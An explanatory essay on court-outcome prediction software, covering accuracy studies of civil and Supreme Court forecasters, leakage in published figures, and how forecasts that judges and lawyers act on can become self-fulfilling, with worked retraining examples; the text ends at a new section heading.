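# How court-outcome predictions change litigation and judging

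## What court-outcome predictors do and how accurate they are

A court-outcome predictor is software that estimates the probability of each possible outcome of a motion, claim or case. Predicting court outcomes is much older than the software. Anyone who thinks about suing guesses at the result, and in 1897 the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes defined the law as a prediction of what courts will do. *The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz, 2026) traces the statistical study of judges' votes back to the 1940s. More recently, language models have made it practical to read hundreds of thousands of court filings and compare each new case with the most similar past cases.

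### One lawsuit and the people who forecast it

Suppose a delivery van knocks down a cyclist, who breaks her wrist and misses two months of work. She is the claimant, or plaintiff in American usage, and the delivery company is the defendant. She asks a lawyer whether she has a case. Many American injury lawyers work for a share of the winnings, so the lawyer has to judge whether the claim is worth months of unpaid work. In an expensive case, a litigation funder, a company that pays the costs of a lawsuit for part of the proceeds, makes much the same judgment. The delivery company's insurer also assesses the claim when it arrives, because it must set aside a reserve to cover the likely cost.

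If the lawyer takes the case, she files a complaint, the document that opens the suit. The company can respond with a motion, a request for the judge to decide something. A motion to dismiss asks the judge to end the case because the complaint, even if everything in it is true, gives no legal ground for a remedy. A motion for summary judgment usually comes later and asks for a decision without a trial because the evidence leaves nothing important in dispute. At any point the two sides can settle, which means they end the dispute on terms they agree on, usually a payment, without a court ruling on who was right. A forecast directly affects how much a side is willing to pay or accept. If the company puts the cyclist's chance of winning $100,000 at 60%, its expected loss is $60,000, so paying her $50,000 looks like a good deal even before legal fees.

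Judges also predict how other courts will rule. Their decisions draw on precedent, meaning earlier rulings, which a court must follow if they come from a higher court in the same system and may find persuasive if they come from elsewhere. A trial judge who expects an appeal court to overturn a ruling has a reason to reconsider it before issuing it.

Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) note in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* that lawyers, insurers and funders predict case outcomes informally, case by case. They cite earlier research in which litigants and their lawyers were overconfident about their own cases. That overconfidence is the main practical argument for using software to make these predictions.

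### From the court record to a probability

Lera and colleagues built a predictor that illustrates how such software works. It uses the court record as it stood on a given day: complaint, answer, motions, briefs, sworn statements, and the judge's orders. A language model reads each document with a fixed list of questions (which area of law, what kind of parties, how much money, what has happened to any motion) and writes a short summary. Another program converts the text into 384 numbers. Documents with similar facts or arguments get similar numbers, so the researchers can search for the 10, 50 or 1,000 finished cases closest to the present one and record how often the plaintiff won. They add the past results of the judge and the law firms in similar cases.

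Together, these make 98 features per document. A standard statistical method that adds together hundreds of small decision trees uses the features to estimate the probabilities that the plaintiff wins, the plaintiff loses, or the case settles. It makes a new forecast with each new filing. For the cyclist, a forecast might be a 25% chance of winning, a 20% chance of losing and a 55% chance of settling.

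How far those numbers can be trusted depends on calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match the frequencies of outcomes. When a calibrated predictor gives outcomes a 70% probability, they occur 70% of the time. Calibration is different from accuracy, which is how often the predictor picks the right outcome. Software that gave every case its court's average rates would be perfectly calibrated, but it wouldn't help the cyclist, because she would get the same answer as everyone else in that court. Other software might pick the right outcome in most cases but give a 95% probability to outcomes that occur 70% of the time. An insurer that used those probabilities to set reserves would lose money, even though the software was usually right.

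### How far ordinary civil cases can be forecast

Lera and colleagues drew a random sample of 102,721 civil cases from twelve American states. It covers both state and federal courts, and the cases began between 1996 and 2022. The cases contain 835,190 filings and orders. Plaintiffs lost 44% of the cases and won 22%, and the remaining 34% settled. The researchers trained the predictor on the earliest 80% of cases and tested it on the latest 20%. They removed from every case the document that recorded the result and everything filed on or after its date, so the forecasts use only what a litigant could have known at the time.

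The predictor named the right outcome for 61% of the test documents. Always guessing settlement, the most common outcome, would have been right for 45%. A simpler version that used only basic facts about the case, without text comparison or the records of judges and firms, reached 58%, so those facts account for most of the 16-point gain over always guessing settlement.

These are shares of documents, and long cases contribute more documents than short ones. Long cases are also harder to predict, so accuracy measured by case would probably be somewhat higher. But the figures may overstate how well the model predicts settlements, because one of its features is the case's procedural status, which can be "pending settlement". Some correct forecasts of settlement may therefore come after the parties have told the court that they are close to a deal.

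The predictor is much more accurate than its average in a small group of cases. When it put the chance of a plaintiff win above 90%, it was right for 97% of documents, and when it put the chance of a loss above 90%, it was right for 95%. Only about one document in twenty gets a forecast that confident, and accuracy falls to about half when the predicted chance is in the middle of the range. Injury claims like the cyclist's belong to tort law, the most predictable area in the sample. Disputes over intellectual property, business and corporate matters, and real estate were the least predictable. Cases in state courts were easier to predict than cases in federal courts.

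More information did not improve predictions in the hardest cases. The researchers compared the basic and full versions on documents where the two disagreed. Among the clearest cases, the full version was right in 90% of the disagreements and the basic one in 2%, but among the most uncertain cases the two were right about equally often. Forecasts also became no more certain as more documents were filed, once the researchers accounted for the eventual length of each case. Cases that are hard to predict when the complaint arrives tend to stay that way. The researchers cannot say whether that is because the law leaves the answer open or because the decisive facts never enter the public file.

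To study settlement they needed a measure of how uncertain each forecast is, and they used entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

where the $p_i$ are the three probabilities. A forecast that puts everything on one outcome has an entropy of 0. An even three-way split has the maximum, about 1.10, and a forecast of 70%, 20% and 10% has about 0.80. Settlement turned out to be most frequent at intermediate uncertainty. About a quarter of the documents with the most certain forecasts came from cases that settled, against more than half at low to intermediate uncertainty and about a third among the most uncertain.

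The low settlement rate among cases with nearly certain forecasts is a little surprising, because two sides who both know the answer should have little to fight over. Lera and colleagues suggest that in many of these cases only one side fights. A defendant who is sure to lose may never answer, so the court enters judgment by default, and the court may dismiss a plainly weak claim on a motion. When the forecast is uncertain, the parties' own estimates may be too far apart for a deal, as in the model that George Priest and Benjamin Klein published in 1984. But part of the curve's shape is a matter of arithmetic. A maximally uncertain forecast gives settlement a probability of one third by construction, and a nearly certain forecast is usually a forecast of a win or a loss. The researchers acknowledge this and treat their explanations as hypotheses.

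The most important result for the question of feedback is that the five most influential features all record how often plaintiffs won the earlier cases most similar to the present one. The identities of the judge and law firms added little beyond that. A forecast that the cyclist will lose is therefore based largely on the losses of earlier plaintiffs with similar claims, whether they lost because the law was against them, they had bad lawyers, or they could not afford to go on. The patterns are also partly local, since accuracy fell to 54% when the researchers trained the predictor on some states and tested it on others.

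Many settlements are private and appear in the court file only as voluntary dismissals. Lera and colleagues couldn't tell these from other dismissals, so they had to count them as plaintiff losses. If the delivery company privately pays the cyclist $50,000 and she drops the suit, her case is counted as a loss. The sample's settlement rate is 34%, while an earlier study of two federal districts put the rate at about two thirds, which suggests that many settlements were miscounted. The predicted probability of losing therefore includes some chance of a private settlement.

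### The Supreme Court

Most forecasting research has studied a very different court, the United States Supreme Court, which chooses its cases, decides fewer than sixty a year after full argument, and either reverses or affirms the lower court. Stiglitz further trained Llama 3.1, an open language model with 70 billion parameters, on the Court's cases from the 2010 term to the 2023 term, using the lower court's decision, the briefs, the transcripts of oral argument and the justices' votes. He then had it forecast the 2024 term, which he had kept out of the training data. The model estimates the probability that each justice votes to reverse, and a simulation combines these probabilities into one for the case.

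A crowd's predictions are a natural benchmark for the model. FantasySCOTUS is an online competition in which players predict every justice's vote, and its organisers publish the combined accuracy each year. The table compares the model with this crowd, with an older algorithm by Daniel Katz and colleagues that Stiglitz reran using only the facts known at the time of argument, and with the rule of always guessing that the Court will reverse.

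| Forecaster, 2024 term | Votes right | Cases right |
|---|---|---|
| Stiglitz's model | 74% | 82% |
| FantasySCOTUS players | 81% | 76% |
| Katz's algorithm, rerun | 68% | 73% |
| Always "reverse" | 65% | 73% |

The bottom row is the baseline for judging the others. The Court mostly takes cases that it suspects the lower court got wrong, so always predicting reversal is right nearly three times in four. The older algorithm did no better than that on case outcomes. The new model did better, but the sample is small. It predicted 46 of 56 cases correctly (82%), compared with 41 for the simple rule, and it identified only seven of the fifteen cases in which the Court affirmed.

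The model's lead over the crowd is just as small. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Congratulations To Kirill Muzyka, Chief Justice of FantasySCOTUS for OT 2024* (2025) reports that the crowd correctly predicted 42 of 55 cases (76.36%), and that the same competition reached 83.05% the term before. With so few cases, chance can move a score of 82% by about ten points either way, so a single term cannot show that the model has overtaken the crowd. The comparison also favours the crowd, because players can read commentary and change their predictions until just before the decision, while the model's prediction is fixed when oral argument ends. Stiglitz acknowledges the small sample and is publishing live forecasts for the following term.

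Theodore Ruger and colleagues compared a six-variable model with legal experts in predicting US Supreme Court decisions for the 2002 term. The model predicted 75% of the cases correctly and the experts 59%. Timing affected the results, because the experts had to answer before oral argument.

The new model's calibration is the better reason to take it seriously. For votes, its stated probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about six percentage points on average, and Stiglitz knows of no earlier Supreme Court predictor that reported such a figure. For cases, the gap was about nine points, but that calculation was cruder, again because there are so few cases.

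Stillwell and Harrington (2026) tested general-purpose language models in *Predicting the Court*, asking GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 to forecast every argued case of the 2025 term. Some of the results were surprisingly accurate, but the usual scores overstated the models' skill. Much of their success in predicting individual justices' votes came from assuming the familiar split between conservatives and liberals, with little analysis of the case at hand. They predicted that split too often, especially in politically charged cases that the Court decided on narrow technical grounds. The term was also easy to forecast. Nielson (2026) writes in *An Unsurprising Term from an Unsurprising Court* that the Court decided almost every case as most observers had predicted. A high score for that term is therefore weak evidence of a model's skill. Newer models may do better, but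 they should be compared in the same way with a simple rule and with people.

### Why many published figures are too high

Some research papers have claimed much higher accuracy than this, including 98% for the European Court of Human Rights and 99% for French courts. *Legal Judgment Prediction* (Medvedeva and McBride, 2023) reviewed 171 papers from the previous ten years that claimed to predict court decisions, and found that only 12, about 7%, used suitable data for the task. Those 12 reported scores between 56% and 79%.

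Most of the others worked from the text of the judgment. A typical study gives the software the "facts" section of a published ruling and checks whether it can identify the result. But the judge wrote that section after hearing both sides, usually knowing how the case would come out. By then the judge had left out what turned out not to matter and decided which witnesses to believe. The software therefore learns to recognise the result from a summary written to support it, and a lawyer with a new client has no such summary.

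In 2021, Medvedeva and colleagues trained models on two versions of the facts in European Court of Human Rights cases, one from the final judgment and one that the court published soon after it received the complaint. They scored the models by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls with both false alarms and misses. The best model scored 0.92 on the facts from the judgments and 0.64 on the early facts.

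Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024), in *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications*, describe this as a case of what machine-learning researchers call leakage, in which the test includes information about the answer, and compare it to teaching to the test. They also give reasons to expect modest scores from studies that avoid leakage: the documents rarely contain the whole context, each jurisdiction supplies limited data, and judges, statutes and precedents change.

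Papers with this design still appear. *The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) reports F1 scores of up to 92.85% for predicting child custody rulings by French appeal courts. A language model extracted the features of each case, such as a parent's addiction or what the child wanted, from the text of the rulings. The design has some merit for the study's aim of testing whether judges differ, because models trained on a single judge's rulings did better than a general model, which scored 82.63%. But the scores are a poor guide to what a separating parent could learn before the hearing, because the features came from rulings written after it. The courts also placed the child with the mother in 67% of the rulings, so always predicting that outcome would have been right 67% of the time.

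Lera and colleagues avoid the main error because they make all their forecasts before the result. Their 61% accuracy still cannot be ranked against figures from other studies. They predict one of three outcomes, so random guessing would be right a third of the time, while most studies predict one of two, so guessing would be right half the time.

### Who uses the software, and what its sellers can claim

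In 2023 Medvedeva and McBride wrote that prediction systems were not widely used. In 2026 Stillwell and Harrington described lawyers as increasingly using language models to forecast litigation. Both statements may well be right for their time, since a lawyer can now ask an ordinary chatbot for a forecast without buying a specialised product. But neither establishes how many lawyers, funders or insurers rely on such forecasts in 2026, or for which decisions. The case that insurers and funders use them rests mostly on their having a reason to. Lera and colleagues argue that confident forecasts could help insurers set reserves and funders price claims, but they don't show how many already use forecasts this way.

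If use spreads, it will probably spread unevenly. Lera and colleagues expect parties who go to court often to be best placed to use forecasts, and forecasts may be most accurate for routine cases. In American state courts, routine cases often pit a company that files claims in bulk against an individual without a lawyer. Laws can also limit use. Since March 2019, as Zambrano explains, France has made it a crime to reuse judges' names to evaluate, compare or predict their professional behaviour, with penalties of up to five years in prison and a fine of €300,000. A product that rates individual judges would therefore be illegal there.

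None of the accuracy figures above comes from a test of a commercial litigation product. Lera and colleagues and Stiglitz built their own predictors, and Stillwell and Harrington tested general chatbots, so the results give a buyer a rough idea of what to expect. A claim of 90% accuracy across ordinary civil cases goes far beyond the best independent evidence, unless it covers only the few most confident forecasts. The figure could also come from leaked judgment text, or from a court where one outcome is so common that always guessing it would score nearly as well. The buyer can check only if the seller shows how it ran the test. In the related market for software that scores people, such as criminal defendants, Kapoor and colleagues describe sellers who promise full automation, point to the fine print when the software performs badly, and call its logic a trade secret. Their evidence does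 not cover litigation forecasts, but secrecy would make those just as hard to check.

A forecast can affect a case without being very accurate, as long as people act on it. In the cyclist's case, this can happen at three points. At filing, the lawyer or the funder can turn her away because the forecast is low, and then no court hears the claim. At settlement, the forecast can change what the company offers, what she accepts, and whether they settle. At ruling, if the judge sees the forecast, it can influence the decision it was meant to predict.

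## How a forecast can make itself true or false

Suppose the delivery company in the cyclist's case asks for summary judgment, and the judge's software gives the motion a 70% chance of success. If the judge takes the number as a sign of what the law requires and grants a motion she would otherwise have denied, the forecast has changed the outcome. Researchers call a forecast performative when people act on it and so change the outcome it is about, or the mix of cases that produce outcomes. For example, a lawyer who turns a client away because of a low forecast changes the mix.

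A self-fulfilling forecast makes the predicted outcome more likely once people know of it, and a self-defeating forecast makes it less likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) illustrates both with hospital examples. A high predicted risk of death can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies. A high predicted risk of readmission can lead to extra care after discharge, which keeps the patient at home, as the hospital wanted, and makes the forecast wrong. In litigation, a company that learns its motion will probably fail might find the missing evidence and win.

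Court forecasts are usually probabilities, so the definitions here use rates. A forecast that a motion has a 30% chance of being granted is self-fulfilling if it moves the rate at which judges grant such motions closer to 30%, and self-defeating if it moves the rate further away. Both definitions compare against the counterfactual ruling, which is the ruling a court would have given if no one involved had access to a forecast.

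A forecast can also be wrong without having influenced anything. For example, software might give a class of motions a 30% chance of being granted, nobody reads the forecast, and judges grant 60% of them. A forecast that was right last year may also be wrong now because the legislature has changed the legal standard. In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) use "performative drift" for changes caused by a model's own predictions and "intrinsic drift" for changes from any other source. Both can happen at once, and the paper points out that standard software for detecting drift cannot tell them apart.

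A 2023 opinion piece in the Budapest Business Journal applied the idea of a self-fulfilling forecast to litigation software. In its account, lawyers drop a case when they learn that the judge seems biased against their argument, and the software's next analysis then shows a stronger bias. The piece includes no data, and the last step doesn't always follow. An abandoned case produces no ruling, so the judge's record could then look more or less biased, depending on which cases remain.

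### From economic forecasts to fixed points

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasting was impossible, because people would react to any sufficiently authoritative forecast and so invalidate it. The sociologist Robert Merton popularised the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in a 1948 essay. His best-known example is a sound bank that fails because its customers believe a rumour that it is failing and all withdraw their money.

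In 1954 two papers responded to Morgenstern. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani wrote about prices, and Herbert Simon wrote about election forecasts, which can draw voters to the leader or the underdog. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey of the field, *Performative Prediction* (2023), Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which don't affect events, from public ones, which can. They asked when a public prediction can still come true.

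Let $R(p)$ be the share of motions that judges grant when the published forecast of that share is $p$. The forecast comes true if $R(p) = p$. The grant rate cannot be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 1, so if $R$ is continuous (has no jumps), $R(p)$ must equal $p$ for some $p$ from 0 to 1. A forecaster who publishes that number will be right, even though publishing it changes what judges do.

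This proves that a correct public forecast exists, but it doesn't show how to find one, and there may be several. The proof also assumes that the outcome changes continuously with the forecast, which fails when people act only once a forecast crosses a threshold. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) uses the example of school counsellors who give extra attention to pupils whose predicted chances fall below a cut-off.

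### What happens when the software learns from its own effects

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, brought the problem into machine learning. Ordinary machine learning assumes a fixed distribution of cases and outcomes, and looks for the model with the smallest average error on it. They let the distribution depend on the model. If $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its forecasts, then $D(\theta)$ is the distribution of cases and outcomes that arises when people use that model. The model's real performance is its average loss, or penalty for error, on the outcomes it helps to produce:

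$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta)}\, \ell(Z;\theta)$$

Here $Z$ is a case with its outcome and $\ell$ is the loss. A model is performatively optimal if it makes this quantity as small as possible. It is performatively stable if no other model would fit the outcomes better, given that those outcomes arose while the stable model was in use:

$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\, \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta_{PS})}\, \ell(Z;\theta)$$

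In practice developers deal with changing data by retraining, which means fitting the predictor again on newer cases, including cases that its earlier forecasts influenced. A stable model is one that retraining leaves unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining reaches a single stable model, whatever the starting point, if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how far the distribution can move when the model's parameters change by one unit. The strong convexity $\gamma$ sets a minimum on how sharply the loss curves upwards around the best fit, and the smoothness $\beta$ caps how fast the slope of the loss changes when the data or the parameters change. When a change in the model shifts the outcomes, refitting to the new outcomes moves the model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ times the original change. If that factor is below 1, each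 correction is smaller than the last and the process settles.

Without the condition, retraining may or may not settle. Perdomo and colleagues constructed cases in which it never does, and they saw both results in a simulation based on credit data. Loan applicants adjusted details such as their number of open credit lines to get a better score. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants could change little, but never settled when they could change a lot.

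### A court that gives some weight to the forecast

A small model shows what the theorem means for a court. Judges decide a class of motions by combining their own view with the software's forecast, so the share they grant is

$$r = (1-w)m + wp$$

where $m$ is the counterfactual rate, the share they would grant without a forecast, $p$ is the forecast, and $w$ is the weight they give it, from 0 to 1. The formula is a simplification, and only studies of real judges can supply a realistic value for $w$.

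Suppose $m$ has long been 30% and the forecast is also 30%. Then a new statute makes these motions easier to win, raising $m$ to 60%. The software still forecasts 30% because it was trained on rulings under the old law. Each retraining sets the new forecast to the latest grant rate.

| Retrainings after the change | Forecast if w = 0.2 | Forecast if w = 0.8 | Forecast if w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
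| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 54% | 36% | 30% |
| 2 | 58.8% | 40.8% | 30% |
| 3 | 59.8% | 44.6% | 30% |
| 5 | 59.99% | 50.2% | 30% |

After $t$ retrainings, the distance that remains is

$$p_t - m = w^t (p_0 - m)$$

The forecast comes within one percentage point of 60% after three retrainings if $w = 0.2$, and after sixteen if $w = 0.8$. Sixteen retrainings take sixteen years if the developer retrains once a year. A predictor trained on both old and new cases would take even longer.

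While the forecast is still adjusting, the software also looks more accurate than it is. In the first period with $w = 0.8$, the forecast is 30% and judges grant 36%. A calibration check shows an error of 6 percentage points, but the forecast is 30 points below the 60% that judges would grant unaided. In general, the visible error is $1-w$ times the true error, so the more judges rely on the forecast, the less of its error is visible.

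The usual loss for a probability forecast $p$ is the squared difference $(y-p)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the judge grants the motion and 0 if not. Its slope with respect to the forecast is $2(p-y)$. That slope changes by 2 for each unit change in $p$, so $\gamma = 2$, and by 2 for each unit change in $y$, so $\beta = 2$. Raising the forecast by ten points raises the grant rate by $10w$ points, so the sensitivity $\varepsilon$ is $w$. Since $\gamma/\beta = 1$, the theorem's condition $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$ is therefore $w < 1$.

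At $w = 1$ judges follow the forecast completely, so every forecast comes true. If it is 30%, they grant 30%, and the change in the statute never shows up in their rulings. The forecast can still change by chance, because each retraining uses a finite number of rulings. With a hundred rulings, a 30% forecast would typically move by four or five points at each retraining, and nothing would correct the change. Over many retrainings it would drift until it reached 0% or 100%, where it would stay.

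A negative $w$ describes a self-defeating forecast, for instance because the side that expects to lose works harder. With $w = -0.5$, the forecast goes from 30% to 75%, then to 52.5%, then to about 64%, and converges on 60%, alternating above and below it.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) studies a more general version of the same equation. In its model, outcomes are the sum of a stable signal, which does not depend on the predictor, and a feedback term proportional to the forecast. In the court, the stable signal is the judges' own view of the motion, with strength $1-w$, and the feedback has strength $w$. Hardt's formulas then give $m$ as the stable point and $w^t$ as the rate of approach, as in the table.

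Hardt also lets the strength of feedback differ between types of case, and each type then converges at its own rate. If judges rely on the software for routine motions and ignore it for unusual ones, forecasts for the routine motions will lag much further behind a change in the law than forecasts for the unusual ones, and a single average for the whole court would hide the difference.

His main result is that even with very strong feedback, above the limit in the 2020 theorem, retraining can still converge if the developer adds a penalty for large predictions. The penalty preserves the pattern of the stable signal but changes its scale, which is a serious drawback when the signal is a probability. In the court with $w = 0.8$ and $m = 60\%$, a penalty of 0.2 in Hardt's formula makes retraining settle faster, but at 30% instead of 60%. An insurer who took the 30% at face value would misprice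 every claim, though a developer who knew $w$ could convert it back to 60%.

### When an exaggerated forecast scores better

The stable forecast in this model equals $m$, so it is also the honest one, but it usually doesn't have the smallest error. With $m = 60\%$ and $w = 0.8$ again, a forecast of 60% is perfectly calibrated and has an average squared error of 0.24. If the software announced 100% instead, judges would grant 92% of the motions, and the average squared error would fall to 0.08. A yes-or-no prediction of "granted" would be right 92% of the time instead of 60%.

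Perdomo and colleagues use the example of a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Similarly, suppose judges would grant 75% of a class of motions unaided and give the forecast a weight of 0.2. The stable forecast is 75%, but a forecast of about 83% has the smallest squared error, even though judges then grant only about 77%. Overstating the grant rate reduces the error because it moves the actual rate further from 50%, where outcomes are hardest to predict. When the forecast has little influence, this gain is small, and Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are then close together. In the court example, if the forecast's weight exceeds one half, the forecast with the smallest squared error is always 0% or 100%.

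A predictor can reduce its error by fitting the world better or by changing the world so that it is easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the first learning and the second steering. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) calls accuracy "a paradoxical notion" when forecasts can affect outcomes. Ordinary retraining isn't a search for the exaggerated forecast, because it fits whatever outcomes the last forecast produced. But a vendor that tried several versions on live cases and kept the one with the best score could end up with an exaggerated forecast without intending to.

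### Two histories from the same merits

In the next example, judges respond only to whether the forecast is above 50%. They grant 70% of the motions with forecasts above 50% and 30% of the rest. This could happen if the software shows a green "likely to succeed" label for forecasts above 50% and busy judges look only at the label.

Suppose the first version of the software gives these motions a 55% chance of success. Judges grant 70% of them, retraining raises the forecast to 70%, and it stays there. If the developer had trained that first version on a slightly different sample of old cases, it might have given the motions a 45% chance. Judges would then have granted 30%, and the forecast would have dropped to 30% after retraining and stayed there. The statute, the judges and the merits are the same in both scenarios, but a ten-point difference caused by the training sample becomes a forty-point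 difference in how often the motions succeed. That difference lasts for as long as judges use the software in this way.

The convergence theorem does not apply to this court because there is no finite limit on how sharply the grant rate responds to the forecast. At the 50% line, the smallest change in the forecast moves the grant rate by forty points. The starting forecast therefore determines the long-run outcome in this court, whereas the theorem guarantees a single stable point that is reached from any starting forecast.

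In both histories, the forecast is perfectly calibrated, its average squared error is 0.21, and the better yes-or-no guess is right 70% of the time. If judges would grant half of these motions without a forecast, one forecast is 20 percentage points above that rate and the other is 20 points below it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the data that arise at a stable point never contradict the model that helped produce them.

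If the reaction pushes the outcome away from the forecast, retraining fails to settle. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is always 0 when the forecast is above one half and always 1 when it is below, so the retrained forecast keeps alternating between 1 and 0. Forecasts of a court's grant rate would alternate in a similar way if a forecast above 50% made opponents fight hard enough to bring the rate down to 30%, while a lower forecast made them relax and let it rise to 70%.

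Perdomo showed in 2025 that forecasts can be calibrated even in the contrary court. His method runs an algorithm that corrects its errors as cases come in, saves every forecasting rule the algorithm used, and picks one at random for each new case. The resulting forecasts are close to calibrated for any bounded outcome, however it responds to the forecast, even if it jumps suddenly. The remaining error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases. In the contrary court, if the software switched at random between 50% and slightly above it, judges would grant half the motions overall, as forecast.

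A calibrated forecast can still be useless. Perdomo constructs a case in which the outcome is one percentage point more likely than forecast when the forecast is 50% or lower, and one point less likely when it is higher. The calibrated forecast is about 50% every time, which explains none of the variation in outcomes and has the largest error of any possible forecast. A forecast of 0% or 100% would be wrong in only one case in a hundred.

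### Why accuracy cannot reveal influence

Suppose an auditor examines 100 motions that the software gave a 70% chance of being granted, and finds that judges granted 70 of them. The same record would result if the judges never looked at the software and would have granted 70% anyway, if they followed it completely regardless of what they would have done alone, or if they responded only to the green label. Accuracy and calibration would be identical in all three cases, so the auditor could not use them to tell the cases apart.

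An auditor can't tell whether forecasts are changing outcomes even by checking their calibration separately for each court, type of claim and size of firm. Perdomo proves that a predictor can meet this stricter requirement, known as multicalibration, while changing the outcomes, so someone who looked only at the resulting data might conclude, in his words, "It's just a great predictor."

This problem mostly does not affect the accuracy figures for ordinary civil cases and for the Supreme Court. Lera and colleagues tested their predictor on finished cases, and nobody involved in those cases had seen its forecasts, so they were private predictions in Grunberg and Modigliani's sense. The forecasts therefore could not have influenced the predictor's 61% score, but the score also does not show how well the predictor would do once lawyers and judges began to read its forecasts.

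A change in a tool's accuracy over time is also hard to interpret. If accuracy rises after a court adopts the tool, judges may be following it, the developer may have improved it, or the court may be getting cases that are easier to predict. If accuracy falls, people might be acting on the forecasts in ways that make them wrong, or the law might have changed.

Hardt offers a way to measure feedback using only the forecasts, provided nothing else is changing. In the court with $w = 0.8$, successive forecasts were 30%, 36% and 40.8%. They rose by 6 points and then by 4.8, and dividing the second increase by the first gives 0.8, which is $w$. The value of $m$ can be calculated from the same three forecasts. But if judges ignored the software while their own views changed gradually, so that they granted 36% one year and 40.8% the next, the retrained forecasts would follow the same sequence. The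 calculation would again give 0.8, though the software's true influence would be zero. Hardt notes that the method fails when the environment drifts in this way, and in most areas of law something is always changing.

### Research designs that could reveal it

*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) shows why it is hard to measure a forecast's effect on rulings from ordinary records. Most predictors always give the same forecast to cases with the same features, so researchers can't see how a judge would have ruled on a similar motion with a different forecast. Adjusting for those features doesn't solve this, because they completely determine the forecast. Unless researchers make strong assumptions about how the forecast and the merits combine, they need some variation in forecasts that doesn't come from the cases themselves. They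 also need a record of the forecasts. A court can keep one for its own tool, but the court file doesn't show forecasts that lawyers obtain privately.

The most direct solution is for a court to show the judge the forecast in a randomly chosen half of its cases. In the first period after the statute changed, with $w = 0.8$, judges would grant 36% of the motions with a forecast and 60% of those without. The 60% is the counterfactual rate. Dividing the 24-point difference between the two rates by the 30-point gap between $m$ and the forecast gives the weight of 0.8.

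If the forecast equals $m$, the two groups will show the same grant rate however closely judges follow the software, so a finding of no difference may mean that the forecasts were right, not that judges ignored them. Adding a little random noise to the displayed forecasts would solve this problem. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that such noise identifies the effect, but they note that an operator may refuse to randomise because of concerns about users' welfare or the commercial value of the forecasts. In court, a judge would see a number that the court knows to be slightly wrong, in a case that matters to someone. Withholding forecasts is easier to defend, since judges have always decided cases without software.

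An experiment also needs many cases to detect a small effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference in grant rates near 50%, at the usual 5% significance level, it needs about 1,600 rulings in each group. For a one-point difference, it needs about 39,000. Even when the judge doesn't see the forecast, the parties may have run their own software before they filed. The experiment therefore measures only the forecast's effect on the judge, and misses claims that people decided not to bring because of a forecast.

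Gower-Winter and colleagues use a more intrusive method to test whether predictions change which cases arrive. It involves imposing predictions in a fixed pattern, swapping them after a set period, and checking whether similar cases become more or less common. In simulations, the method detected strong feedback well but often missed weak feedback when the periods were short. It also raised false alarms in up to 20% of runs with no feedback. Each run used 100,000 cases. A website that recommends videos can supply that much data, but few courts could, and fewer would agree to give litigants arbitrary forecasts.

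Staggered introduction is more practical. If a state gives the software to some of its courts a year before others, researchers can compare the change in the first group with the change in the courts still waiting. This comparison removes the effect of a new statute that affects every court equally. But courts with a growing backlog may ask for the software first, and their grant rates might have changed without it. The state could set the order at random, but it would still have only a few dozen courts to compare. Many lawyers also work in several of these courts, and a firm that learns from forecasts in one will apply the lesson in the others.

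The simplest design compares courts that have the tool with courts that lack it, but it is also the easiest to get wrong because the courts may differ in their law, judges and mix of claims. For example, France bans profiling judges by name, but its legal system also differs in other ways from those of countries without a ban. Forecasts may also influence courts that have no official tool, since any lawyer can now ask a chatbot for one.

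To test whether judges respond to a label that changes at 50%, researchers can compare motions just above that line with motions just below it, without running an experiment. A motion at 51% should be almost the same as one at 49%, so a sudden jump in the grant rate between them suggests that the label caused it. This method works only if nothing else changes at the line, and it measures the label's effect only for motions near the line, as Mendler-Dünner and colleagues warn. Judges could respond quite differently to the label on motions at 90%.

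The most serious weakness in all of these comparisons is that a forecast can affect even the cases from which it was withheld. A ruling that a forecast influenced can become a precedent, and a judge who has no forecast may follow that precedent. The withheld cases then no longer show what the court would have done without the software. Precedent also conflicts with the assumption, in the framework of Perdomo and colleagues, that the same model produces the same distribution of outcomes whenever people use it. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues leave such spill-overs between cases as an open problem.

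To see how much this matters, suppose that in the court model $m$ starts at 60%, the forecast at 30% and $w$ at 0.5. Each year, the judges' unaided view moves halfway towards the previous year's grant rate in the cases with forecasts, and the developer retrains the software on those cases.

| Year | Forecast | Granted, forecast withheld | Granted, forecast shown | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
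| 1 | 30% | 60% | 45% | 15 points |
| 2 | 45% | 52.5% | 48.8% | 3.8 points |
| 3 | 48.8% | 50.6% | 49.7% | 0.9 points |
| Long run | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

A trial of the software that began in year 3 would show a difference of less than a point between grant rates with and without forecasts, and researchers might conclude that the software hardly matters. By then, the software would already have lowered the grant rate in cases decided without a forecast by more than nine points, and in the long run the court's grant rate would settle ten points below where it would otherwise have been. The trial would correctly measure the effect of a forecast on an additional case but miss the effect of earlier forecasts on the law. To measure that effect, a court would have to record its grant rates before the software arrives and withhold forecasts in some cases from the first day. It would also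 need a comparison court that neither uses the software nor follows the precedents of courts that do, to show how the law would have developed without it.

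## Which claims lawyers take on

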